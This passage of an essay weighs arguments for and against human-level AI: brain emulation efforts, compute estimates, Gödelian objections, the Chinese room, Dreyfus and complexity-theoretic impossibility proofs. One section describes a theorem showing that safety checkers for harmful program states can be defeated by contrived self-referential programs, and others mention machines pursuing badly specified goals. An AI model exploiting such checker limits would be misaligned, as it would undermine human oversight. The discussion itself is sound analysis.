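The worm is a more discouraging case. Researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986, and volunteers in a project called OpenWorm have worked on a simulation since 2011. One of the most advanced models, BAAIWorm, includes 136 neurons and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards a chemical, but not the rest of its behaviour. Researchers mainly lack measurements of how each neuron responds to its inputs. They have enough computing power, since an ordinary home computer can run a worm model.

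Some simulations are already as large as a human brain. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors, at between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. Their simulation isn't a copy of a brain, because they had no human connectome and estimated the connections from medical scans that divide the brain into 3-millimetre cubes.

An article in The New Atlantis warned about such labels in 2009, after news reports that a computer had matched a cat's brain. It pointed out that researchers could simplify the neurons further, use the saved computing power to add more, and call the result "human-scale". Its more serious objection was that nobody knew which biological details a model could leave out. The brain may be so redundant that small errors cancel out, or they may add up to very different behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues still list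 this as unresolved 16 years later.

### The fruit fly of March 2026

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the start-up Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walked across sand in search of banana, stopped to clean dust off its antennae, and then ate. Dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickered beside it. A couple of days later, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Millions of people saw the posts. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one.

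Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) then explained that the team had connected parts other researchers had already published. For the brain, they used the 2024 fly model. (Shiu himself worked on the project and also co-wrote the 2025 report.) They added a separate model of the fly's visual system and a virtual body called NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator.

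The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds, in a loop:

1. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how the other neurons respond.
3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into simple commands, such as to turn, go forward, groom or feed.
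4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds. Its movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

The commands don't specify how to move six legs. The team left that to controllers in the body software, which had already been trained to imitate the movements of real flies. In a living fly, thousands of neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands into leg movements, but the demonstration left them out. Eon compares its method to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine.

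Neuroscientists objected that this was nothing like an upload. One of the most detailed replies, *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed. The foundation argues that when a body's controllers can already make it walk, they can hide almost any failure in the brain model. Even a random number generator could produce fly-like behaviour through the same controllers. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The flickering neurons in the video came from the visual model, while the other model sent the body its commands. Carboncopies says a real test would involve looking inside the brain model to check, for instance, whether it keeps track of direction with the same internal compass as a living fly. An upload of a particular fly would also need that fly's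 memories.

The objection about the body seems decisive against the video. A few lines of simple code (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same scene. Eon's post includes no comparison with such a script or with random signals, so viewers can't tell how much the connectome contributed. It may have contributed a good deal, but the evidence for that comes from the 2024 tests against real flies, which predate the video.

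Eon Systems was much more careful in its technical post than its chief executive had been. It says the simulated vision is "decorative" for now because it has little effect on the fly's behaviour. The neurons are highly simplified, and learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The team chose by hand how strongly some brain signals should affect the body, and reads only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. The fly can't yet flee from a threat, and 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. Eon also warns against treating the results as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

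Andregg has defended the word "upload" by saying that uploading comes in levels. But if a partial upload counts, Shiu and colleagues had already uploaded a fly in 2024, so the announced upload was not the first.

The plan for a mouse is even harder to believe. The largest piece of mouse brain that has been densely mapped is one cubic millimetre, out of well over 400. On the 2025 report's figures, imaging the whole brain would alone take twenty of the fastest electron microscopes about four years. A mouse model finished by 2028 would almost certainly have to rely on guesses for most of its wiring.

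### How much computing a brain does

Computing power may not be scarce, even if wiring data and measurements are. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating how much a computer would need, measured in FLOPs, or basic arithmetic operations.

The most direct way to estimate the computing power needed is to count the brain's signals. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Another method starts from a part of the nervous system whose job a computer can already do, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. A third uses physics to set a ceiling, since the brain runs on about 20 watts and erasing a bit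 of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be needed.

These estimates are for doing the brain's tasks by any method. Copying the brain's own workings may take more. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP per second. Multiplying by 86 billion gives about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for a human brain, if human neurons take no more computation to simulate. The largest supercomputers can already exceed that. The harder problems are holding the whole model in memory and moving signals between thousands of chips quickly enough. More realistic models of neurons would take more computation.

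The same numbers allow a rough comparison with the training of AI systems. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second will do about 10²⁴ by the age of thirty. As of September 2025, the largest training run for which the research group Epoch AI had published an estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 500 times as many. Even at 10¹⁷ operations per second, the top of the range from counting signals, the brain's thirty-year total would be about a fifth of the training run's.

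If these estimates are roughly right, developers already have enough computing power, and machines still fall short of people because something else is missing, such as better algorithms or different data.

The comparison doesn't show that a system trained this way is as capable as a thirty-year-old, let alone 500 times more capable. FLOP measure how much work a computer does, and a badly designed program can do any amount of work and still learn very little. A baby also starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, which the thirty-year total leaves out. The estimate for the brain could be far too low. If matching it took 10²¹ FLOP per second, thirty years would come to 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the training run's total.

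### What slow progress means for the argument

The emulation argument holds up fairly well despite these obstacles, because it only requires emulation to be possible within centuries. Most of the obstacles involve cost, scale and missing measurements. A few hundred people have taken about forty years to get from mapping the wiring of a worm to mapping that of a fly. That pace is a good reason not to expect a human emulation soon, but it is weak evidence that nobody will ever make one.

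Chalmers's argument would be weakened more if nobody could work out how a brain behaves from its structure, even with every molecule labelled. Researchers would then need recordings of the living brain, which they may never get for humans. Chalmers could reply that he needs only a working brain, not a copy of a particular person's. Researchers could measure how each type of human neuron behaves in tissue left over from surgery, and adjust the model until it worked. But that would be closer to designing a mind than to copying one, and the argument would lose much of its appeal, which is that copying doesn't require anyone to understand how thinking works.

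The worm is the best animal to test this on. It is cheap to keep and has only 300 neurons, and researchers can stimulate some of them while watching how the others respond. If a well-funded team measured everything it could about the worm and still couldn't make a model that behaved like one, that would cast serious doubt on the second premise of the emulation argument. Nobody has yet tried this on that scale.

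Brain copying is probably the wrong thing to focus on for anyone worried about the next few decades. It supports the claim that human-level machines are possible, but systems that learn from data overtook it long ago as the more likely way to build one.

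## Objections from logic, understanding and the body

Some critics think that no amount of progress in brain mapping or machine learning could produce a machine that matches a person. Their reasons come from mathematical logic, the philosophy of mind, the study of skill, and biology. Some of these objections, even if correct, would not rule out a machine that could do nearly everything people fear.

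### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, called axioms, with definite rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction in it. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic is incomplete, meaning it has true statements that nobody can derive within it. He showed how to construct such a statement, which amounts to "This statement is unprovable in this system". If someone derived it, it would be false, and the system would contradict itself. So nobody can derive it in a consistent system, which makes it true.

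Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has a limited number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions. We could write them all down, and the result would be a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a statement of Gödel's kind that it cannot produce as true.
3. A human mathematician, looking at the system from outside, can see that the statement is true.
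4. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

Engineers could add the statement the machine can't prove to its axioms, but the new machine would have another statement it couldn't prove. The same happens if they program the machine to keep adding such statements automatically. Turing had already objected that a person can triumph over only one machine at a time. Lucas replied that he didn't need to beat them all, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine has to say which machine it is, and he can then find a statement that defeats it.

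The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that the statement is true. Gödel proved only that *if* the system is consistent, the statement is true. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that a machine could prove that too. To know that the statement is true, the mathematician must also know that the system is consistent. If the system is meant to model his own mind, he must know that his own reasoning is consistent. But Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So if we are machines, we should expect to be unable to establish our own consistency by our own reasoning, and it is hard to see what in our experience suggests otherwise. The system might also be as complicated as a brain, which nobody could check for contradictions by reading through it.

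Lucas anticipated the objection that people are inconsistent machines, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him. He answered that our inconsistencies are mistakes, which we correct when we notice them. In an inconsistent formal system every statement is provable, whereas people are not willing to assert just anything. He also thought that we have to assume we are consistent in order to think at all.

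That may be a good reason to act as if we were consistent, but it doesn't show that we are. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was close to common sense and turned out to contain a contradiction. The mathematicians who relied on it were presumably as determined to avoid contradictions as he was.

Even if Lucas were right, his conclusion would do little to reassure anyone afraid of machines, because a machine that failed only on its own Gödel statement could still replace every worker in an office. Lucas accepted that a machine might outdo people in nearly all respects and that the question it can't answer is trivial. He wanted to show that minds are different from machines, without claiming that minds are superior.

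### Penrose's version

Roger Penrose argues in both *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that nobody can build an artificial mind without new physics, according to McCarthy's *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995).

Penrose was more careful than Lucas. He first argued that our reasoning can't be a formal system that we could know to be sound. A sound system proves only truths. Chalmers accepts this, but says we could still be a sound system whose soundness we can't establish. Penrose tried to rule that out, arguing that we could inspect the system's axioms and rules one by one and see that each was valid. Chalmers replies that the system might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians could in theory restate it as axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the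 brain, and inspecting them wouldn't tell us whether they were valid.

A second argument, near the end of the same chapter of *Shadows*, impressed Chalmers more. Most commentators had missed it, and it doesn't require anyone to inspect the system. A mathematician supposes that a system F captures all of her mathematical reasoning. She trusts her reasoning, so if she is F, then F is sound, and so is the larger system made by adding the statement "I am F". She can therefore see that the larger system's Gödel statement is true. But the larger system can't prove that statement, although it should include everything she can work out by supposing that she is F. She concludes that she isn't F, and the same reasoning applies to any other system.

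Chalmers thinks the contradiction comes from a thinker's certainty that she is sound, and would arise whether or not she was a machine. Suppose she is certain that she is consistent, and considers the statement "I do not believe this statement". She can work out that believing it would lead to a contradiction. Because she is certain that this won't happen, she concludes that the statement is true and so believes it, which is the contradiction. No step in this reasoning involves computers, so Chalmers rejects the claim that we know for certain that we are sound and still allows that we may be machines.

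Penrose (1996) replied that his argument applies only to the class of statements asserting that a particular computation never stops. The paradoxical statement isn't in that class. He described an imaginary thinker that judges every statement in the class correctly and judges nothing else, and pointed out that it could trust its own answers without contradiction.

This is a fair answer to the charge that trusting oneself always leads to paradox. But Penrose stipulates that his imaginary thinker is never wrong, and human mathematicians don't have that guarantee. He says that the point of proof is to produce belief, and mathematicians do believe in their methods. However, his argument works only if they know that these methods never fail, which is a much stronger claim.

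### A theorem about trusted machines

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use self-reference of the same kind to prove a narrower result. They consider AI systems that either answer a question or abstain, and they define their terms strictly:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
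- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

One proof shows that no system can be accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner all at once. In the simplest case, the system's job is to determine whether programs eventually stop. Someone writes a program that first asks the system whether that same program will stop. If the system answers that it will, the program loops forever. If the system gives any other answer, or abstains, the program stops immediately.

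A program can be written to run forever if a given system answers that it stops, and to stop otherwise. An accurate system can't answer that this program stops, because the answer would be wrong, so the program does stop. People who trust the system to be accurate can therefore prove that the program stops, but the system can never give that answer itself.

The result depends heavily on the definitions. Human mathematicians aren't accurate in this sense, since they sometimes publish mistaken proofs. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine that reasons as well as they do and is occasionally wrong. A second machine that assumed the first was accurate could also prove that the program stops, although a similar program written about the second machine would defeat it. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior, and that a system with this limitation could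 still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

Similar limits hold for systems that give approximate probabilities instead of definite answers, and for systems that check whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. So nobody should expect a safety checker to reason as well as people, never make a mistake, and have users who can rely on it never making one. The programs that defeat the checker are contrived, since they have to consult the checker about themselves. Still, the theorem is a reason to worry a little more about relying on machines, and it gives no reason to think they will be weak.

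### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) assumed that a machine could succeed at its task and asked whether it would understand what it was doing. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could answer this way because its programmers had given it information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" for the view that such a program literally understands the story and also explains how people understand it.

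Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people pass him sheets of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. Unknown to him, the sheets contain background information, a story, and questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are the answers. Eventually the rules and his skill at following them become so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer would do to run the program, Searle concludes that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either.

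Searle (1984), in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, a radio lecture, set out the reasoning behind the story:

1. A computer program consists entirely of rules for manipulating symbols by their form.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about Kansas City is about Kansas City.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough to give anything a mind.

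Searle's opponents mostly dispute his claim that manipulating symbols can't be enough for meaning. According to the systems reply, the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Searle added that if symbol processing were enough, we might have to say that stomachs understand things, since one can describe digestion as information processing too.

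John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had a good reply to Searle's version in which the man memorises the rules. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he calls the man Mr. Hyde and the Chinese-speaking process in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy thinks that Jekyll does, provided that other conditions for understanding are met. A process can have properties that the thing running it lacks, just as a laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitation console can play games that the laptop can't play directly.

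This shows that Searle needs a further argument to get from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing in the man understands", but it doesn't show that Jekyll understands anything. Searle finds that idea absurd and McCarthy doesn't, and neither has a test that would settle it.

The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot that sees through a camera and moves its own arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected to things in the world. Searle responds by putting himself inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols now come from the camera and others control the motors, but he doesn't know that. When the robot picks up a hamburger, he receives another meaningless squiggle. He also points out that anyone who gives this reply has conceded that manipulating symbols alone isn't enough for understanding. That is a fair point against strong AI as he defined it. But his first response again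 assumes that if the man inside doesn't understand, the robot can't, which the systems reply denies.

Searle denied that running a program could be enough to make a machine think, even a program that simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He accepted that machines can think, writing that "we are precisely such machines", and allowed that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think as well.

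### Whether the danger depends on understanding

Searle stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so an employer who needed a Chinese translator could use the room. In the 1984 lecture, he expected computers to become much better at simulating human behaviour, but said this was irrelevant to whether they had minds.

He also pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't leave anyone wet. That is true, but some simulations produce real results. A simulated calculator gives real sums, and an emulated lawyer would write real contracts.

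Searle later argued that his view made machines less dangerous. In a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which warns that very capable machines could destroy humanity, he wrote that such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and so couldn't set out to kill us because of their own desires. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, quotes this passage alongside the computer scientist Stuart Russell's reply to similar objections. Russell was concerned that machines would be able to make high-quality decisions in pursuit of goals that people had specified badly, not that they would become conscious.

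Russell seems clearly right that a machine can do harm without real motivation. A chess program doesn't want to win in Searle's sense, but it will still beat you. Searle himself found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill everyone they saw, and the robots' lack of beliefs wouldn't make their victims any safer.

Losing a job or a life to a machine would be just as bad whether or not the machine had a mind, but other fears do depend on whether machines have minds. If Searle is right, people should worry less that a machine will hate us, that humans will no longer be the only beings who understand the world, or that we will mistreat conscious machines. If machines replaced humanity, we might also think the loss was greater if they had no inner life than if they could enjoy being alive.

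### Dreyfus on skill

Hubert Dreyfus's objection, unlike Searle's, was mainly about performance. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption behind most AI research of the time, that intelligence consists of applying explicit rules to explicit facts. Beginners may learn to drive or play chess by following rules, but experts mostly don't rely on them. An experienced driver slows down for a child near the kerb without consulting a list of hazards. People recognise what matters in a situation because they have long experience of similar ones, and because their bodies and needs make some things matter more than others.

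Writing more rules doesn't solve this problem, because someone also has to specify when each rule applies. Suppose the man in Schank's restaurant leaves without paying because the fire alarm goes off. The programmers could add a rule about fire alarms, but then they would need another for false alarms, and another for a customer who set off the alarm himself. Almost any fact might be relevant, and they can't write a rule for each.

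This was a very good objection to the programs of Dreyfus's day. Programs built from hand-written rules did well on small, tidy problems and badly outside them. The objection is much weaker against neural networks, because nobody has to write rules about restaurants for a language model. The model can answer the question about the fire alarm because training on a very large number of examples has adjusted its weights, and learning from examples is closer to how Dreyfus thought people became experts.

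Dreyfus's case was strongest against rules about a subject, such as restaurants or driving. A neural network still follows rules, since the computer multiplies and adds numbers exactly as its program specifies, but those rules are about arithmetic. Similarly, a person's neurons presumably obey physical laws while the person drives, but that doesn't mean the person is following a rule book. Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules wouldn't capture ordinary human skill, but this didn't show that no digital computer could have it.

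Dreyfus's point about the body is harder to dismiss. A language model learns about heat, hunger and heavy furniture mainly from what people with bodies have written. That may leave gaps in what it can do, particularly in physical work. Researchers can test for such gaps, and engineers can also train networks on video or put them in robots. If a robot trained this way still couldn't cope with an unfamiliar kitchen, that would support Dreyfus, but it wouldn't show that the obstacle was permanent.

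### Living things and their goals

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made a related argument from biology in 2022. They used the word "affordance" for an opportunity or obstacle that something presents to an agent with goals. For instance, a screwdriver affords turning a screw, but also opening a tin of paint, wedging a door or scraping mud off a boot. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

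1. General intelligence requires an agent to find and exploit new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because they depend on the agent's goals and on whatever else is around.
3. An algorithm can deal only with possibilities that someone has defined in advance.
4. So no algorithm can find new uses as living things do, and general intelligence is out of reach for AI based on algorithms.

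They connected this to where goals come from. An organism has to constantly rebuild its own parts to stay alive, so things can be good or bad for it. A machine has no such stake in what happens, and its goals come from the people who built it.

The step from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them" is doubtful. Nobody can list every English sentence either, but a short program with a dictionary and some grammar can produce sentences that nobody has written before. Similarly, a program that could predict how objects behave could try out combinations and detect when one achieved its goal. In 2019 OpenAI reported an experiment in which simulated players, rewarded only for hiding or finding, learned hide-and-seek in a virtual world with movable boxes and ramps. Some of the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which the researchers hadn't known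 was possible in their simulation.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that the simulation's code had already fixed everything that could happen in it, whereas the real world is open-ended. That difference is real, and one experiment in a virtual playground can't settle the matter. But a person's brain doesn't contain a complete list of the uses of a screwdriver either. If a brain finds new uses by physical processes that a computer can simulate, a computer can find them too. If no computer can simulate those processes, the biological argument depends on something like Penrose's new physics, which would need evidence.

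The claim about goals may well describe a real difference between organisms and today's machines, but it is less clear that the difference protects anyone. Evolution gave people hunger and fear, yet people form their own plans to deal with them. A machine could likewise form its own plans to pursue a goal that someone else gave it, and it could do harm without having chosen that goal, as an army's drones can.

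The table shows which premise of the emulation argument each objection contradicts, and whether the objection is about what machines can do or only about what they are.

| Objection | Premise it denies | Does it limit what machines can do? |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines | The brain is a machine, if the brain alone produces our reasoning | Yes, but only on statements that hardly matter in practice |
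| Gödel's theorem shows that thinking needs new physics | People will be able to emulate the brain, if they use only ordinary computers | Yes for computers, but not for devices that use the new physics |
| No system is accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner | None | Yes, on contrived problems, and it limits how far people can rely on machines |
| The Chinese room | An emulation would be human-level AI, if that requires a mind | No, only what they are |
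| Skill is not rule-following | People will be able to emulate the brain, if they use only hand-written rules | Yes for programs of hand-written rules, but much less for trained networks |
| Only living things find new uses and set their own goals | People will be able to emulate the brain, if they use algorithms | Yes as regards new uses; the origin of a machine's goals is mostly about what it is |

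## Objections that human intelligence is too complex to compute or model

Some critics accept that the brain is a physical system that a computer could simulate in principle, but think that nobody will ever find the right program. They argue either that the search would take an astronomical amount of time or that people can't produce the mathematics the program would need. If either claim is right, Chalmers's arguments could be correct about what is possible in principle and still mislead us about what engineers can do.

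### The learning problem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) give the most rigorous form of the first claim, a theorem, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find one that fits in her computer's memory.

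The standard she has to meet is very low. Let B be the set of behaviours the program can choose from, and B_s the ones a person might show in situation s. A program A is good enough if

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Suppose that in any given situation, 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like. A random choice would be human-like 1 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat that rate by a small margin, ε. Ingenia needs only a small chance, δ, of finding such a program. Both ε and δ may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of n, the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation.

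According to the "Ingenia theorem", this problem is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n³. For an input of 100 digits, n³ is a million steps, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. But if the number of steps doubles with every extra digit, the same input takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years, and ten more digits would raise that to about 41 million years.

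More exactly, the theorem is that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

The difficulty is finding the program, not running it. Cognitive scientists generally assume that human thinking is tractable. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* argues that a process that needed millions of years and more particles than the universe contains couldn't explain how people think. The theorem is compatible with this assumption, because it allows every program Ingenia considers to run quickly.

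### How the proof works

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive samples from some source, each consisting of a string of digits and a single yes-or-no label. You also have a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which. The two cases could hardly be more different, but a result by Shuichi Hirahara from 2022 implies that telling them apart is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

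1. Suppose there is a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if the problem is intractable. So there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

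They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one substantial part of it such as language. They call existing systems "decoys" that behave unlike people in a vast number of situations. They argue that splitting the job up wouldn't help, because if engineers could quickly build and join the parts, they would have a fast method for building the whole.

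### Whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in the second step. The supposed method learns from human behaviour, but the proof gives it samples from any source a computer can sample efficiently. A method that works on human behaviour could fail on other sources, just as someone who can learn any human language in a year may still be unable to crack a cipher.

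Human behaviour is one particular source of data, and it has a great deal of structure. People playing chess mostly make legal moves, and people talking mostly produce grammatical sentences. A computer can quickly generate data with no structure that a learner could use, for instance by passing each situation through a cryptographic scrambling function, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that.

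Guerzhoy shows that the proof's mathematics is not specific to people, so if the proof worked, it would also establish that no machine can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known test collection. Neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

In their appendix, van Rooij and colleagues do say that the method has to work regardless of where the data come from. On that reading the proof can work, but the theorem then shows only that some quickly computable functions can't be learned quickly, which specialists have known since the 1980s. It doesn't show whether human behaviour is among them. Drawing up a timetable is also intractable in general, yet schools produce one every year because each needs to solve only its own. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, says that complexity theory has no practical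 bearing on what AI or people can do, since its results mainly concern exact and fully general solutions. That goes a little too far here, because the Ingenia theorem allows for luck and rough approximations, but the post is right that generality is the problem.

The closest thing to a defense of the theorem is that its proof uses only sources that a computer can sample efficiently, not completely arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows gibberish no person would ever write. Van Rooij and Guest stand by their conclusion and relied on the theorem again in a 2026 article about combining psychology with AI. Radboud University's announcement of the article included a warning from van Rooij against treating AI as "a cheat code".

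A better defence might be that human behaviour contains unlearnable parts because people can carry out almost any procedure, including cryptographic ones. Guerzhoy considers this too. People can't hold much in their heads, so they do long calculations on paper, and if the data includes the written steps, the procedure becomes much easier to learn. There would still be exceptions, such as a spy who encrypts messages with a secret pad. No machine can learn to predict the output from examples, but the spy's husband can't either, and nobody would say that he lacks human intelligence.

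A repaired proof would also have to account for the built-in biases of real learners. No learner is best at every possible problem, but one whose design suits a particular problem can learn it from far fewer examples. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suited natural images. Children have an even better start because they inherit a brain shaped by evolution, and they learn human behavior from about twenty years of quite limited experience.

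Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution did the hard part and that engineers would have to do it again. But Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that evolution is a physical process too. If producing human-level organisms is intractable, then either something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, or the standard belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution is wrong. Of the two, he would sooner doubt the standard belief. It seems easier to doubt that producing such organisms was intractable, although our existence can't rule out a fluke, for the reasons Shulman and Bostrom gave.

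Even if the proof were sound, it would apply only to imitating people. Under the theorem, a behaviour counts as correct only if a person might have produced it, but a chess program can beat every human player with moves that no person would consider. The paper treats "human-like" and "human-level" intelligence as the same, but people who fear machines are mostly worried about human-level intelligence.

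The theorem's supporters also tend to explain away the evidence against them. Van Rooij and colleagues write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. That is often good advice, but as a general rule it would let them dismiss any test a machine passed. Their argument is stronger when they attack the claim that human-level AI is inevitable, which nobody has proved. Guerzhoy agrees with them about that, and doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

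### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the second claim, that people can't produce the mathematics, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025). They restate the case and answer critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They are strict materialists, so they don't think the mind contains anything nonphysical. They argue that people and their surroundings are "complex systems", which constantly exchange energy with their environment, evolve, and have no fixed set of possible states. In their view, mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes.

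Their formal argument depends on the idea of ergodicity. Roll one die 6,000 times, and the average will be about 3.5. Roll 6,000 dice once each, and the average will be about 3.5 again. A process is ergodic if, as here, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. In symbols, for a quantity X that changes over time,

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞

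The left side is the average over time for a single case, and E[X] is the average over all possible cases. In a non-ergodic process, the average over time either doesn't settle on a value or settles on a value other than E[X], so what happens to you depends on where you started and what has happened since.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, each player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. These average 1.05, so average wealth across all the players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and a win followed by a loss turns £100 into £150 and then £90, a loss of about 5 per cent a round.

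After 100 rounds, players who started with £100 have about £13,000 on average, but the typical player has 52p, because a few very lucky people hold nearly all the money. About one player in seven is still ahead, and that share falls towards zero as the game goes on. The average across players is therefore a very poor guide to what is likely to happen to any one of them.

### From a changing world to impossibility

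Landgrebe and Smith get from non-ergodic processes to the impossibility of human-level AI roughly as follows:

1. Human beings and their environment are complex systems, and so behave non-ergodically.
2. The situations a machine will meet in use therefore never follow the same distribution as the data that developers collected to train it.
3. Training makes a model's average error small on the collected data. A small error there guarantees a small error later only if both sets of data come from the same fixed distribution.
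4. So no amount of training can produce an adequate model of human intelligence, and nobody can write down the equations by hand either.
5. A computer can only carry out an algorithm, and an algorithm needs a model. So no computer will have general intelligence.

Non-ergodic behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems that past data will never match future data. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, but anyone can model it perfectly. The chance of a win is the same in every round, so a program that had seen only the first fifty rounds could estimate the odds for the fifty-first very well. A good modeller would study the multiplier applied to wealth in each round, which is ergodic, rather than wealth itself, which is not.

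Landgrebe and Smith say that the example doesn't generalise, because real complex systems lack the gamble's regularity. They may be right that such systems are much less regular, but then their irregularity is what makes them hard to model, and the theory of ergodic processes doesn't establish how irregular human life is. Human life clearly has some regularity. People speak in grammatical sentences, get hungry around midday and look for their keys where they last saw them. Landgrebe and Smith themselves accept that language models mostly get syntax right. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the rest a machine can learn.

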